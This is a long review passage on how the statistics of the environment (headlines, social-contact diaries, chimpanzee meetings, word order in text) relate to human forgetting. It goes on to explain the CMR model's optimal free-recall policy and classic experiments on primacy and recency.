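### Tweets, Reddit comments and the span of an item's use

Words with exactly two appearances were fairly rare in the 1991 records, and more detailed histories would have been rarer still. *The environmental basis of memory* used two much larger collections, tweets from popular sources and comments on popular sections of Reddit, to study how the full pattern of a word's past appearances predicts its return. The two collections had very similar statistics, which also agreed with those from the smaller studies.

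The data showed that an item's range, the span of time over which it occurs, is important. Suppose two words have each been used six times, most recently yesterday, but one first appeared 90 days ago and the other last week. Their frequency and recency are the same, but the first has been useful for three months and the second may be a fad. The standard ACT-R equation ranks the second word higher because its traces are younger, no matter how long both words then go unused. That may be part of why the existing memory models predicted word use poorly. Range was critical to the new model that outperformed them. These measurements of the environment changed the theory of memory, rather than just confirming a curve that psychologists already knew.

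### Meetings between people and between chimpanzees

People had to remember each other long before there were headlines to remember. For *We'll Meet Again*, Pachur, Schooler and Stevens (2014) paid 40 young adults from universities in Berlin to keep a diary of their social contacts for 100 days. A contact was a conversation of at least five minutes or a written message of at least 100 words. On average, each participant recorded 77 different people and about eight contacts a day.

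Each day of contact in the previous 30 raised the chance of contact on the next day by about three percentage points. For recency, the fitted equation was

odds of contact = 0.63 × (days since last contact)^(−0.91)

which gives a 39% chance one day after the last contact and 7% after ten days. The actual curve has spikes at 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, which probably reflect weekly routines. They were clearest for face-to-face meetings and barely visible for email. Anderson and Schooler's strength equation contains nothing that could reproduce these spikes. The theory might still account for them through context, since arriving at a Tuesday class is itself a cue to the people in it.

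Pachur and colleagues also checked for averaging. The recency exponent was 1.08 for people with 6–15 contacts in the window and 0.60 for people with 1–5, though these groups are broad enough to leave some averaging within them. Among people with exactly two contacts, the exponent was 0.70 if the contacts fell on consecutive days and 0.36 if they did not. Recency therefore predicted future contact even with frequency held constant, and spacing had the same kind of effect as in the headlines.

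The chances of meeting different people fit the theory less well. Anderson and Schooler converted need odds into recall time by assuming that the odds of different memories follow a power-law distribution. The chances of meeting different people followed an exponential distribution much more closely, both in the pooled data and for 31 of the 40 participants. If the need odds for memories of people are also distributed exponentially, a power function in need would no longer imply a power function in recall time.

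In *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, Stevens, Marewski and colleagues (2016) applied the method to 19 years of observations of wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park. They counted two animals as in contact on a day if observers saw them in the same group at least once. The community had 143 members over the period, which makes 10,153 possible pairs. The data had one entry for each pair on each day. About 90% of the entries were unusable, mostly because the observers could not have known whether the animals met or because one was not alive or not in the community. This left 4.9 million usable entries.

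The chance that a pair would meet again rose linearly with past contact, from a base of 14% by about five percentage points for each of the previous 15 days on which they had met. A power function fitted the effect of recency better than an exponential did, scoring 84.2 against 98.2 on a measure where lower is better. That difference favours the power function by about 1,100 to 1. The paper prints a far larger ratio, which its own scores do not support. Stevens and colleagues also averaged over all pairs without separating close companions from distant ones, so stable differences between pairs could account for much of the recency curve, as they do in the imaginary newspaper.

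Stevens and colleagues then pooled three older experiments in which captive chimpanzees saw an object, waited, and earned food by picking it over a different object. Again, a power function described forgetting better than an exponential, by 53.9 to 62.3. They argue that captive animals, who live constantly with the same companions, could not have learned this pattern from their social lives, so natural selection is a more likely explanation. But this argument covers only social experience. The memory test involved objects, and food, keepers and toys might recur in a captive chimpanzee's life much as companions do in the wild.

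### How far back the order of words matters

In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much the arrangement of earlier words helps to predict later ones. He used ten collections of documents, including fiction, news, talks and spontaneous speech, in languages such as English, Turkish, Japanese and Finnish. He took a target of 30 tokens from the middle of each document, then gave a language model more and more of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. At each length, he recorded the model's perplexity on the target, which measures how uncertain the model is. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

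He repeated each measurement with the same preceding tokens in random order. The quantity of interest is

*P*(*d*) = fall in perplexity per added token, in order − fall per added token, shuffled

Suppose extending the context from 64 to 128 tokens lowers perplexity from 20.0 to 18.4 when the text is in order, and from 26.0 to 25.4 when it is shuffled. Perplexity falls by 0.025 per added token for the ordered text and by about 0.009 for the shuffled text. *P* is the difference, about 0.016, at a distance of roughly 90 tokens.

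Across the ten collections, *P*(*d*) fell approximately as 1/*d*, with a mean exponent of 1.04. A power function fitted better than an exponential in all ten and was the best of five candidate curves in eight. With an exponent of 1, a token 1,000 places back contributes a tenth as much as one 100 places back, but the stretch from 100 to 1,000 contains ten times as many tokens as the stretch from 10 to 100, so the two stretches contribute equally in total. This equality is rough, because measuring the gain in log-probability instead of perplexity gives an exponent of 1.18, at which each tenfold stretch contributes about two-thirds as much as the one before it.

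This quantity differs from the chance that a word recurs. If "Qaddafi" appeared 500 tokens ago, it is more likely to appear now. The shuffled text also contains "Qaddafi", so the subtraction is designed to remove the benefit of repetition and leave the value of word order. Anderson and Schooler counted repetition and ignored order, so the similarity between 1.04 and their exponents is not a replication, and the need-probability theory does not predict that the numbers should agree.

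The subtraction was essential because the model's perplexity on random tokens also fell with context length in a way that resembled a power function, although there was no structure to find. After subtraction, almost none of that decline remained. The same procedure gave no clean power function for DNA or protein sequences, using models trained on those sequences. Barenholtz also shuffled the sentences in language data while keeping each one intact. Sentence order mattered mainly within about 100 tokens. Over longer distances, most of the benefit of context came from the sentences themselves, regardless of order.

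Barenholtz also tested for primacy directly, by removing one earlier sentence at a time and measuring how much worse the prediction of the target became. Sentences nearer the target mattered more. After correcting for distance, he found that the earliest sentences in the context had no special value in transcripts of talks. In fiction, the first one or two had a slight advantage, at most about a tenth of an average sentence's effect, perhaps because they introduce characters who return later. If language models give extra weight to the start of their input because this helps predict text, the benefit at this scale is very small.

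These measurements come close to the retrieval demand that a language model faces in training, but they were themselves made with a language model, which is an important limitation when using them to explain model behaviour. If the measuring model makes poor use of distant text, that text will appear less valuable than it is. The random sequences guard against finding structure where none exists, and a second model gave similar results, but neither check can reveal structure that both models miss. Both are transformers, and Barenholtz suggests repeating the work with other designs.

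### From a match to an adaptation

Anderson and Schooler believed that memory has its form because of the form of the environment, but they acknowledged that the match might be accidental. Power functions are common in nature, so finding one in both memory and the environment is weak evidence on its own. The shared spacing pattern is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because a specific interaction between two time intervals, including its direction, would have to match by chance.

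The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth, as Stevens and colleagues report, questioned whether newspaper headlines resemble the environment in which memory evolved. The diaries and the chimpanzee observations partly address this concern, and the variety of records makes it less likely that researchers picked only ones that worked. But Schooler took part in all of these studies, so work by other groups is especially useful. Cao, Afrasiabi and Austerweil (2020), in *How does modern life affect memory retrieval*, analysed *New York Times* headlines from 1919 to 2019. Over the century, popular words became more likely to recur and uncommon words less likely, while the overall likelihood of recurrence stayed fairly constant. They predicted recurrences accurately with a model in which each appearance of a word temporarily makes another more likely, which is further evidence that rates of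 use change. Two years of headlines from the 1980s therefore sample a changing environment. If memory is tuned to that environment, the tuning must either be relearned as it changes or depend on features that last.

A more basic difficulty is that memory helps to create the environments in these studies. Journalists write about what they and their readers remember, and parents repeat words that they have recently used. Anderson's correspondents had to remember him before they could write. Participants in the Berlin study recorded 70% of their contacts as self-initiated, and people are more likely to call a friend who comes to mind. The pattern also held for contacts that others initiated, but those may also have depended on memory. Chimpanzees, too, may seek out companions they remember. If forgetting shapes what people say and whom they meet, then patterns in headlines and diaries will resemble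 forgetting curves whether or not memory is adapted to the environment. Barenholtz similarly hypothesizes that text may have the 1/*d* structure he found because earlier material becomes less accessible in the writer's mind. Records of events that do not depend on any creature's memory, such as storms or the ripening of fruit, would help to distinguish memory's adaptation to the environment from its influence on it.

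A match in shape also doesn't show that memory performs well. When Press and colleagues used Anderson and Schooler's strength equation to decide which headline words a cache should keep, it did only slightly better than discarding words at random. The best practical rules relied heavily on frequency. The ideal rule, which uses knowledge of future headlines to discard the word that will go unneeded for longest, had a recency curve that fell faster than a power function. Press and colleagues point out that the equation was designed to rank an unlimited store, not to manage a small one, so this is not a fair test of the original theory. Still, the results mean that the best retention curve depends on the job as well as on the environment. The strength equation was the only rule that reproduced the spacing effect.

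None of these studies changed the environment to test whether memory would change with it. Comparing species could serve as a natural test. Baboons live in cohesive groups whose members are in constant contact, so Stevens and colleagues expect that baboons' meetings would not follow the power function found for chimpanzees. If baboons still forget the way chimpanzees do, adaptation to social contact becomes a less likely explanation.

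Experiments on people can control how often items recur. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?* describes predictions for tests in which people see a long stream of items and judge whether each one is old or new, with the pattern of repetitions taken from real life, set by the experimenter or mixed. The predictions use a "reciprocal square-root law" linking an item's probability to the speed of retrieval. A law of this kind follows if memory divides a fixed total speed among its items to minimise average retrieval time. If item *i* is needed with probability *p*ᵢ and retrieved at speed *v*ᵢ, the average retrieval time is the sum of *p*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ, which is smallest when each speed is proportional to √*p*ᵢ. Retrieval time is then proportional to 1/√*p*ᵢ, so an item 100 times as likely to be needed takes a tenth as long to retrieve.

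Omnicuris' *environmental patterns predict memory performance*, a summary for doctors of a 2026 paper by Anderson and colleagues, reports that the speed of word recognition correlated highly with probability in the environment. The researchers tested natural, random and equally spaced orders of presentation, and their algorithm also predicted results from other kinds of experiment. Such predictions are stronger evidence that memory adapts to the environment than a shared shape is, but a fixed memory mechanism would also respond differently to different orders of repetition. To show adaptation, an experimenter would have to expose people to a world in which, say, long-absent items are the most likely to return, and then find that they forget new items differently.

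## Why starting from the beginning of a list can be the best way to recall it

The way things recur in the world gives a reason to favour recent memories, but not the first words of a list, which are the oldest on it. Zhang, Griffiths and Norman looked for a reason in free recall itself. Using a standard model of memory search, they found that the strategy that recalls the most words is to return to the first word and work forwards.

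### How the CMR model works

The model is the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, which Polyn, Norman and Kahana published in 2009. It assumes that people carry a mental context, a running blend of whatever has been on their mind lately. Each new word shifts the blend:

new context = *ρ* × old context + *β* × context that the word brings to mind

The drift rate *β* runs from 0 to 1, and *ρ* takes whatever value keeps the size of the context constant. During study, a word brings to mind associations from before the experiment, which modellers call its pre-experimental context. "Duck", for example, might evoke ponds and bread.

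When a word appears, the model links it to the current context before the word changes that context. Suppose the list is "duck", "apple", "lamp", the drift rate is 0.6, and the three words have nothing in common. Then *ρ* is 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

| Word | Context linked to the word | Context after the word |
|---|---|---|
| duck | start | .80 start + .60 duck |
| apple | .80 start + .60 duck | .64 start + .48 duck + .60 apple |
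| lamp | .64 start + .48 duck + .60 apple | .51 start + .38 duck + .48 apple + .60 lamp |

If recall begins at once, the person's context is still the one at the bottom right. Each word gets support in proportion to the overlap between the current context and the context linked to that word, which comes to .51 for "duck", .64 for "apple" and .80 for "lamp". Recency arises because little has happened since the end of the list. Each step back through the list multiplies the support by 0.8. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) derives an exponential decline of this kind for this family of models in general.

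Support then determines what the person recalls, with some noise. The chance of recalling a word is proportional to e^(*k* × support), where a higher *k* means less noise. With *k* at 5.38, a value estimated from human data, the person recalls "lamp" first 61% of the time, "apple" 26% and "duck" 13%.

### What a recalled word brings back

Recalling a word changes the context again, by the same equation but possibly with a different drift rate. The word can now bring back two things: its pre-experimental context and its study context, meaning the one that the model linked to it during the list. A setting called *γ* fixes the share that comes from the study context. The two lead in different directions, as the example shows when the person has just recalled "apple":

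| What "apple" brings back | Support for "duck" | Support for "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Its pre-experimental context | 0 | .60 |
| Its study context | .80 | .80 |

The pre-experimental context of "apple" joined the blend only after "apple" appeared, so the model linked it to the next word, "lamp", but not to the previous word, "duck". It can therefore cue only later words, while the study context overlaps equally with both neighbours. People's recall looks like a mixture of the two, with steps in both directions but more of them forwards.

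After each word, the model may also stop, with probability

e^(−*ε* × support for words not yet recalled ÷ support for words already recalled)

With *ε* set to 2.72, a value also taken from human data, the chance of stopping is 7% when the remaining words have as much total support as the recalled ones, and 26% when they have half as much.

None of this produces primacy, so the usual version of CMR adds it by multiplying the support for early words. When Zhang and colleagues fitted that version to one set of data, the multiplier was 5.7 for the first word, 1.3 for the second and almost exactly 1 from the third onwards. The multiplier describes the primacy effect without explaining it, so for their analysis they replaced it with a choice of starting point. Recall could begin with the context from any position, from just before the first word to just after the last.

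### The best settings for a ten-word list

The goal was to recall as many words as possible, with no penalty for errors and no reward for speed, which matches the instructions people usually get. The analysis also needs limits, since a searcher who could jump anywhere without noise would recall everything. Zhang and colleagues treated the noise in retrieval and the stopping rule as fixed limits. They estimated both by fitting CMR to the recall of 31 undergraduates, who each studied 30 lists of ten nouns. They then used a computer to search for the values of the other settings that maximised recall.

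| Setting | Fitted to the students | Best for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate during study | .79 | .99 |
| Drift rate during recall | .49 | .99 |
| Share of study context brought back, *γ* | .40 | .001 |

The best starting point was the beginning of the list, and repeated searches from different initial values reached the same answer.

At a drift rate of 1, each word replaces the context completely. The model links "duck" to the start-of-list context, "apple" to the context of "duck", and "lamp" to the context of "apple". At the test, returning to the start-of-list context cues "duck". The context of "duck", such as ponds and bread, then cues "apple", and the context of "apple" cues "lamp". Each word cues only the next one, so the person recalls the words in the order they studied them.

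Complete drift makes forward recall much more reliable than slower drift does. When a person has just recalled the first word of a ten-word list and brings back only its pre-experimental context, with *k* at 5.38, the second word comes next 96% of the time if drift during study was complete, but only 39% of the time if it was 0.6, because slower drift spreads the support over all the later words. The chain also suits the stopping rule, since it directs all the support to a word not yet recalled. In simulations with complete drift and *γ* at 0, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) found recall in exactly the order of study, while drift rates of 0.7 gave a more human pattern with occasional skips.

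Backward recall could start from the end-of-list context, which is already active, but CMR has no cue that leads only backwards. Only the study context supports backward steps, and it supports forward steps just as much.

If one link in the chain fails, though, the person can lose every word after it. When Zhang and colleagues made some words fail to attach to their context, or made retrieval noisier, the best drift rate during study fell below 1. Each word then had links to several neighbours, so recall could continue past a gap. They also tried a version of CMR that sometimes recalls words from earlier lists, as people do. The optimum moved only a little, to drift rates of .94 and .88 and a *γ* of .17.

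### When a person cannot get back to the start

People often begin with the last few words, which seems to violate the policy of starting from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may want to start at the beginning but fail, because they first have to suppress the end-of-list context and recover a much older one.

Someone who fails to return to the start of the list needs almost the opposite settings. With complete drift, the context at the end of the list contains only the last word's own associations, and the model has linked no word to those. The settings that make forward recall nearly perfect therefore leave this person without a cue. This person recalls more if context drifted slowly during study, which keeps all the words close together in context, and if recall brings back study contexts, which allows backward steps.

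The drift rate during study has to be a compromise, because it is set before the person knows where recall will begin. For someone who gets back to the start on 80% of lists, with noisier retrieval (*k* = 3), Zhang and colleagues found that the best drift rate during study was 0.6. On the other 20% of lists, the best *γ* was .93, so the person should rely almost entirely on study contexts. This doesn't work above a study drift rate of about 0.8, because too little of the earlier context survives. The need to compromise could be one reason why the students' fitted drift rate was .79 and not .99, although noise during study would have the same effect.

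The analysis assumes that people can get back to the start of the list, and how they do so is a separate problem. Healey and Wahlheim (2023), in *PEPPR*, observe that some context models do little to explain how people first activate a context that is no longer recent. They compared two mechanisms within CMR: moving backwards step by step, and reinstating the older context before the person starts to respond.

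### Do people who recall more follow the policy?

If the policy is optimal, people who come closer to it should recall more. Zhang and colleagues tested this on existing data from 171 young adults, who each studied 96 lists of 16 words. The top 17 people recalled 85% of the words on average, and the other 154 recalled 59%. The top group started recall with the first word more often (*p* = .02) and with the last word less often (*p* < .01). Across all 171, people with a stronger preference for forward steps tended to recall more, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation was .25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's ranks.

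Participants rarely used this policy. More than half started with the first word on fewer than seven of their 96 lists, and a quarter never did. Even the top group usually started with one of the last few words. The data support a difference of degree between better and worse performers, most of whom were far from the optimum.

The analysis also predicts that the best direction of recall depends on the starting point. Because participants rarely began recall with the first word, Zhang and colleagues compared lists on which it appeared among the first four words recalled with lists on which it never appeared. On the first-word lists, the top performers showed a stronger forward preference than the rest (*p* < .01). On the other lists, they made more backward steps (*p* < .001), as predicted. However, their forward preference there was still sizeable and did not differ reliably from everyone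 else's, although it should be minimal under the policy. The top group's forward preference was weaker on these lists than on the first-word lists (*p* = .03), but this result deserves some caution because the paper reports a test statistic of 1,235, and the maximum for comparing two sets of 17 scores is 289.

Correlations like these don't show whether recalling items in this order improves memory or a good memory makes the order possible. But Zhang and colleagues ruled out one trivial explanation, that top performers will always look optimal. They simulated 171 people with random settings far from the optimum, and the best performers did not resemble the optimal policy.

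An older experiment by Howard and Kahana is closer to a causal test. Sixty-one people studied 12-word lists and recalled them either immediately or after ten seconds of arithmetic, without knowing in advance which. The arithmetic helps to clear the end-of-list context, and after it people began with the first word more often (*p* = .04) and showed a stronger forward preference (*p* = .02). In immediate recall, the top fifth of participants made more backward steps than the rest (*p* = .025). In delayed recall, they had a stronger forward preference than the rest, but the difference was significant only for steps to the very next word. The delay changed how people searched, as predicted, but this doesn't show that searching that way made them recall more.

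In 1976 Joseph Dalezman manipulated the starting point directly by telling people to begin recall with words from the beginning, middle or end of the list. The instructions changed which words they recalled best but left the total largely unchanged. Zhang and colleagues reply that a good start helps only if the right steps follow, and that the instructions did not control those steps. This reply is consistent with their model, but it means that their central claim, that people would recall more if they adopted the whole policy, still needs an experiment that changes both the starting point and the steps that follow.

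### The likeness to the method of loci

Greek and Roman orators memorised speeches with a technique that closely resembles the policy. In the method of loci, a person learns a fixed route through a familiar building or street, then mentally walks it, placing one item at each location. To recall the items, they walk the route again from the beginning. Zhang, Norman and Griffiths had earlier made the same comparison in *The method of loci is an optimal policy for memory search*, but with a different goal, minimising the effort of retrieval.

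On their account, the method works partly because it solves the two problems that keep people from the optimal policy. The front door is always easy to return to, so the end of the list no longer determines where recall begins. People also already know the route, so they can attach items to it in sequence even at speed. Attaching items to a memorised list of "peg" words, or to a timeline of vivid personal memories, produces similar improvements. Neither technique needs a spatial route, which suggests that the fixed sequence matters more than the places along it.

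Each word in the CMR chain is the cue for the next, so a lost word can break the chain. A memorised route is different because someone who finds the kitchen empty can still walk on to the garden. The network in *A neural network model trained on free recall* learned something closer to the route, since it recalled items in order using an internal code for their position in the list. All three memory techniques provide strong, ready-made cues as well as an order, so their success doesn't show how much the order itself helps. Asking trained users to visit their locations in a random sequence would separate the two effects.

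### What the argument takes for granted

The case for recalling a list forwards depends on CMR's assumption that a word's own associations enter the context only after the word has appeared. Modellers adopted this design because it reproduces the forward preference in human recall, so using the model to show that this preference is optimal is partly circular. The derivation still adds something, because the design doesn't determine where recall should start or imply that people who follow the order more closely will remember more.

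Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, defend CMR's design by showing that it corresponds closely to an architecture engineers developed for machine translation, in which a network carries a running state through a sentence and can look back at its earlier states. Engineers chose this architecture because it translated well, not to imitate memory, so its similarity to CMR suggests that using context in this way is effective. (Networks of this kind also learn much the same recall policy when trained to recall as many words as possible.) But translating a sentence is a different problem from recalling unrelated words, and translation engineers later moved to transformers, which don't carry a running state.

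*RECAPP-XPR* also describes a rival explanation for why people recall neighbouring words together, Douglas Hintzman's suggestion that later words remind people of earlier ones during study. The associations would then already exist before the test, and retrieved context would not be needed to explain them. Zhang and colleagues' analysis also leaves out meaning, since it assumes the words are unrelated. They acknowledge that if several animals are scattered through a list, "duck" may lead to "horse" wherever "horse" appeared, and there may then be no stable optimal order.

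Treating the stopping rule as fixed is another simplification. *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) instead optimises the decision to stop. In its model, a person estimates a memory's strength by monitoring how well the search is going, then applies Anderson and Milson's stopping rule to that estimate. The model predicts that people will search longer before giving up on a stronger memory. Two experiments confirmed this, and when people could choose between two targets, they prioritised the stronger one. If people control when they stop, the optimal policy for a list should include that decision, and adding it could change the policy's other settings.

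Finally, the analysis explains where recall should start better than it explains which words people remember. A chain favours early words because fewer links have to hold. If each link held 95% of the time and a break ended recall, a person would recall the first word on 95% of lists and the tenth on 60%, with a gradual decline in between. Murdock's curves instead drop steeply over the first three or four words and then stay flat through the middle of the list, so the higher accuracy for early words probably needs an additional explanation, such as extra rehearsal of those words.

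### Recency as a help and as an obstacle

Anderson and Schooler treated recency as useful because things that came up lately are likely to come up again. In the analysis of free recall, recency is an obstacle because the end-of-list context draws people away from the best starting point. The two accounts are compatible if the value of recency depends on which memories are likely to be needed. A slowly drifting context makes recent memories very easy to retrieve, which is a sensible default when they are the ones most likely to be needed. In free recall, all the items are equally likely to be needed, so this default has no special value and makes the start of the list harder to reach.

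This reading implies that people should use the default when it is good enough and override it when it isn't. In *Beginning at the beginning*, Tan, Ward and colleagues (2016) found such a switch with lists of four to six words. People asked for every word tended to begin with the first, while people asked for only one or two began near the end. But they knew the number in advance, so they might have studied the lists differently. In *Control processes in short-term storage*, Ward and Tan (2019) therefore waited until each list had ended to tell 25 students how many words to recall. The students still tended to begin with the last word when asked for one and with the first word when asked for all. When asked for two, they tended to begin with the second-last, so that one step forward would complete the task. They must have chosen where to start at retrieval, which fits the idea that people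 make the effort to go back only when the task rewards it. However, the earlier experiment predates the optimal-policy analysis, so the analysis explains the switch after the fact.

In CMR, support for an item falls exponentially as new items arrive, whereas the odds that a headline word or a correspondent will return fall as a power function. A context with one drift rate can't match that environment over both minutes and months. Several contexts drifting at different speeds could come closer, for the same reason that pooling common and rare words produced a nearly straight line in the imaginary newspaper. Zhang and colleagues optimised the drift rate for a ten-word list, but deriving it from the statistics of everyday life would link the two accounts more strongly.

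## Experiments on people: what causes primacy and recency

To find out what causes primacy and recency, experimenters remove a suspected cause and check whether the effect remains. An early explanation was the two-store account, which Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin set out in 1968. They proposed that people keep a few items in a short-term store by rehearsing them, and that the longer an item stays there, the stronger its record in a long-term store. This would explain recency, because the last words of a list are still in the short-term store when recall begins, so people can report them at once. It would also explain primacy, because the first words face little competition for rehearsal and so leave strong long-term records.

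Context accounts such as CMR explain recency without a temporary store. They attribute it to how little a person's mental context has changed since the last words appeared.

### A delay before recall

In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested whether the recency effect would persist after a delay. According to Save My Exams' *Key Study*, a revision guide, 46 men studied 15 lists of 15 words and recalled each list either immediately or after a delay of 10 or 30 seconds. During the delays, the men did a number task designed to prevent rehearsal. The recency effect was smaller after 10 seconds and gone after 30, while the primacy effect remained after both delays.

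The two-store account predicts this, because the number task displaces the last words from the short-term store without affecting long-term records. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* reports two experiments in which list length and the meaningfulness of the material affected recall of the early items, while delay affected only the late ones.

Craik, Gardiner and Watkins (1970) studied a related finding called negative recency, in which people who take a surprise test on all their lists at the end of a session do worst on the words that ended each list. This may be because they first recalled those words from a short-term store and so formed little long-term memory of them.

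Ward and colleagues describe a result from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch that is harder to explain with the two-store account. People studied 16 words for free recall while holding six digits in mind for serial recall. Six digits should nearly fill a short-term store and leave little room for the last words, yet the recency effect was as large as usual. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that recency did not come from the system that held the digits.

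### Rehearsal and the first words

Rundus (1970), in *An Analysis of Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, made rehearsal audible. Twenty-five students at Stanford studied lists of 20 nouns, each shown for five seconds, and rehearsed aloud whichever words they liked. When "research" came up as the fourth word of one list, for example, a student said "research, reaction, hoof, research". Rundus counted the five-second periods in which each word came up:

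| Position in list | Periods in which people rehearsed the word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 |

The number of rehearsals per word drops steeply over the first five words and then levels off, much as recall does in Murdock's curves. When Rundus compared words that had received the same share of rehearsal, those from the first four positions were recalled no better than those from the middle. To explain primacy, ACT-R has to assume that people rehearse early words more, and these results support that assumption.

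Rehearsal also makes primacy harder to separate from recency, because an early word that someone is still repeating at the end of the list is in effect a recent one. People recalled 96% of the words they had rehearsed in the final five seconds, wherever those words had appeared in the list, and 93% of the time they began recall with one of them.

These are correlations, and people might rehearse the words they find easiest to remember. Rundus describes an earlier experiment in which he, Fischler and Atkinson controlled rehearsal by telling people to repeat only the word on display. Primacy shrank sharply, recall of the middle words fell slightly and recency did not change. A small primacy effect remained, so rehearsal is probably the main cause of primacy but not the only one.

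### Distraction between the words

In 1974 Robert Bjork and William Whitten had people study lists of ten word pairs, with 12 to 20 seconds of a distracting task before and after every pair, not just after the last one (described in Poltrock and MacLeod, 1977, *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*). The recall curve still had its usual bowed shape. On the two-store account it should have been flat, because the task prevented people from giving the early pairs extra rehearsal and cleared the last pairs from the short-term store. Bjork and Whitten concluded that the two-store account was "certainly incomplete, if not wrong".

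A single kind of memory can produce both the loss of recency in Glanzer and Cunitz's procedure and its return in Bjork and Whitten's. This example compares the last two words of a list in which each word takes two seconds. If the strength of a memory falls as a power of its age, with ACT-R's usual exponent of 0.5, the last word's advantage depends only on the ratio of the two words' ages. For a context model, suppose 80% of the old context remains after each word and 25% after 30 seconds of distraction. The last column below uses CMR's choice rule with *k* = 5.38, as in the earlier example.

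| Procedure | Ages of last two words | Strength of last ÷ second-last | Chance of recalling last ÷ second-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | 2 s and 4 s | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| 30 s of distraction at the end | 32 s and 34 s | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| 30 s of distraction after every word | 32 s and 64 s | 1.41 | 2.4 |

The last word is 32 seconds old in both bottom rows, but it stands out only when the word before it is much older. The context model's full recovery depends on the assumption that distraction leaves a quarter of the old context. If it left only a tenth, the last two entries would be 1.1 and 1.5, a partial recovery. Healey and Kahana note in *Is Memory Search Governed by Universal Principles or Idiosyncratic Strategies?* that recency in people does depend on how the gap between items compares with the delay before recall. The rational account fits this too, because a memory matched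 to an environment in which need falls as a power of time would also be sensitive to ratios.

Poltrock and MacLeod defended the two-store account by arguing that strategies explained Bjork and Whitten's result. In their first experiment, 60 students studied lists of ten words, counting backwards by threes for 15 seconds before the first word and after every word. The computer chose half the lists at random, and the students were tested only on those. Students who took recall tests showed primacy but no recency. A new group, which had a recall test after every list, did show recency. Poltrock and MacLeod inferred that recency came from a retrieval strategy that people develop only with regular testing.

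That may explain why recency appeared and disappeared, but people still had to remember the last words through 15 seconds of counting. The defence keeps the short-term store as the explanation of recency in ordinary lists, but it requires a second explanation for lists followed by counting.

Their evidence on primacy is stronger. Students who expected to recall the words showed primacy, and students who expected only to recognize them did not. The difference persisted in a surprise final test, even when that test used recognition and even for lists that had not been tested before. Since recognition requires little search, the students who expected recall had probably stored the early words better. Glenberg, in *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects*, reports four experiments that also put a distracting task between word pairs. Making the task harder reduced primacy, and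 so did not telling people that they would need to remember the pairs. Neither change affected recency, so recency does not seem to depend on a deliberate effort to memorize.

*A Context-Based Theory of Recency and Contiguity in Free Recall* (Sederberg, Howard and Kahana, 2008) presents a model in which a single drifting context produces recency both in immediate recall and in lists with distraction throughout. The model also accounts for recall after a delay. This removes the main reason to insist on a separate temporary store, although people could have both.

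There is also direct evidence that context affects recall. Kahana and colleagues describe an experiment in which scuba divers learned words on land or under water and forgot far more when tested in the other setting. Interference between memories also causes forgetting. Newer memories can disrupt recall of older ones (retroactive interference), and older memories can disrupt recall of newer ones (proactive interference).

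### Serial recall

Theories of serial recall developed largely separately from theories of free recall. The best-known theory of serial recall is the phonological loop, which Ward and Beaman describe as the idea that people quickly forget even small amounts of verbal material unless they rehearse it. Psychologists proposed it to explain why speech affects serial recall, for instance why people do worse with similar-sounding words.

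People also often recall items in the wrong order. Someone who studies F, K, R, T, L, M may report F, K, T, R, L, M, swapping two letters but omitting none. Misplaced items usually end up near their correct positions. People also confuse items that look alike, such as *p* and *q*.

Free recall of short lists also tends to start with the first word and continue in order, so Ward and colleagues tested serial recall with lists of up to 15 words. Twenty people read the words aloud and then had to write each one in the numbered row that matched its position, but they could fill in the rows in any order. As lists grew from four words to seven, each extra word cut the share of trials that began with the first word by 18 percentage points, compared with 17 for another 20 people doing free recall.

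The starting point mattered here as well. For six-word lists, these are the proportions of words that people put in the correct row:

| First word written | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | .96 | .57 | .40 | .23 | .25 | .55 |
| One of the last four | .21 | .20 | .30 | .42 | .70 | .90 |

The bottom row shows strong recency in serial recall, a task known for lacking it, although people again chose where to start. Much of the usual serial recall curve may therefore come from requiring people to start with the first item.

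People may start recalling short lists from the first word because the whole list is still in a short-term store. Spurgeon and colleagues tested this by adding arithmetic to the task. People started from the beginning less often than in immediate recall, but they still tended to do so, so a temporary store cannot fully explain the tendency. The policy that Zhang and colleagues derived offers another explanation, since the start of a short list should be easier to return to.

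Recent models try to explain both free and serial recall with retrieved context. According to Gunn and Polyn's *Bridging CRU and CMR in Free and Serial Recall*, Lynn Lohnas showed in 2024 that a variant of CMR could reproduce key features of serial recall. Gunn and Polyn compared CMR with a simpler model, context retrieval and updating (CRU), which Gordon Logan had developed for typing and serial recall. They treated each difference between the models as a switch, then fitted many combinations of settings to free recall of words and serial recall of letters.

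CRU fitted free recall substantially better when given some of CMR's features. CRU's rules for stopping and for confusing similar letters also helped CMR with serial recall.

One difference is that in CRU, a recalled item never brings back its study context. Under the policy that Zhang and colleagues found best for free recall, it brings back almost none of that context. The instructions for serial recall therefore impose a strategy close to the best one for free recall. But CRU explains primacy no better than the usual version of CMR does, because it too builds in an advantage for early items, by letting the precision of encoding change with position.

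### Changing when people need a memory

To test whether memory adapts to need, an experimenter has to control how likely people are to need each memory, and a simple way is to tell them the odds. Golding, Roper and Hauselt, in *To forget or not to forget*, marked each word as having a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of appearing on a later test, and people's recall of the 50% words fell between their recall of the other two. This shows that people take need into account, but it doesn't test the theory's more specific claim about the shape of forgetting over time.

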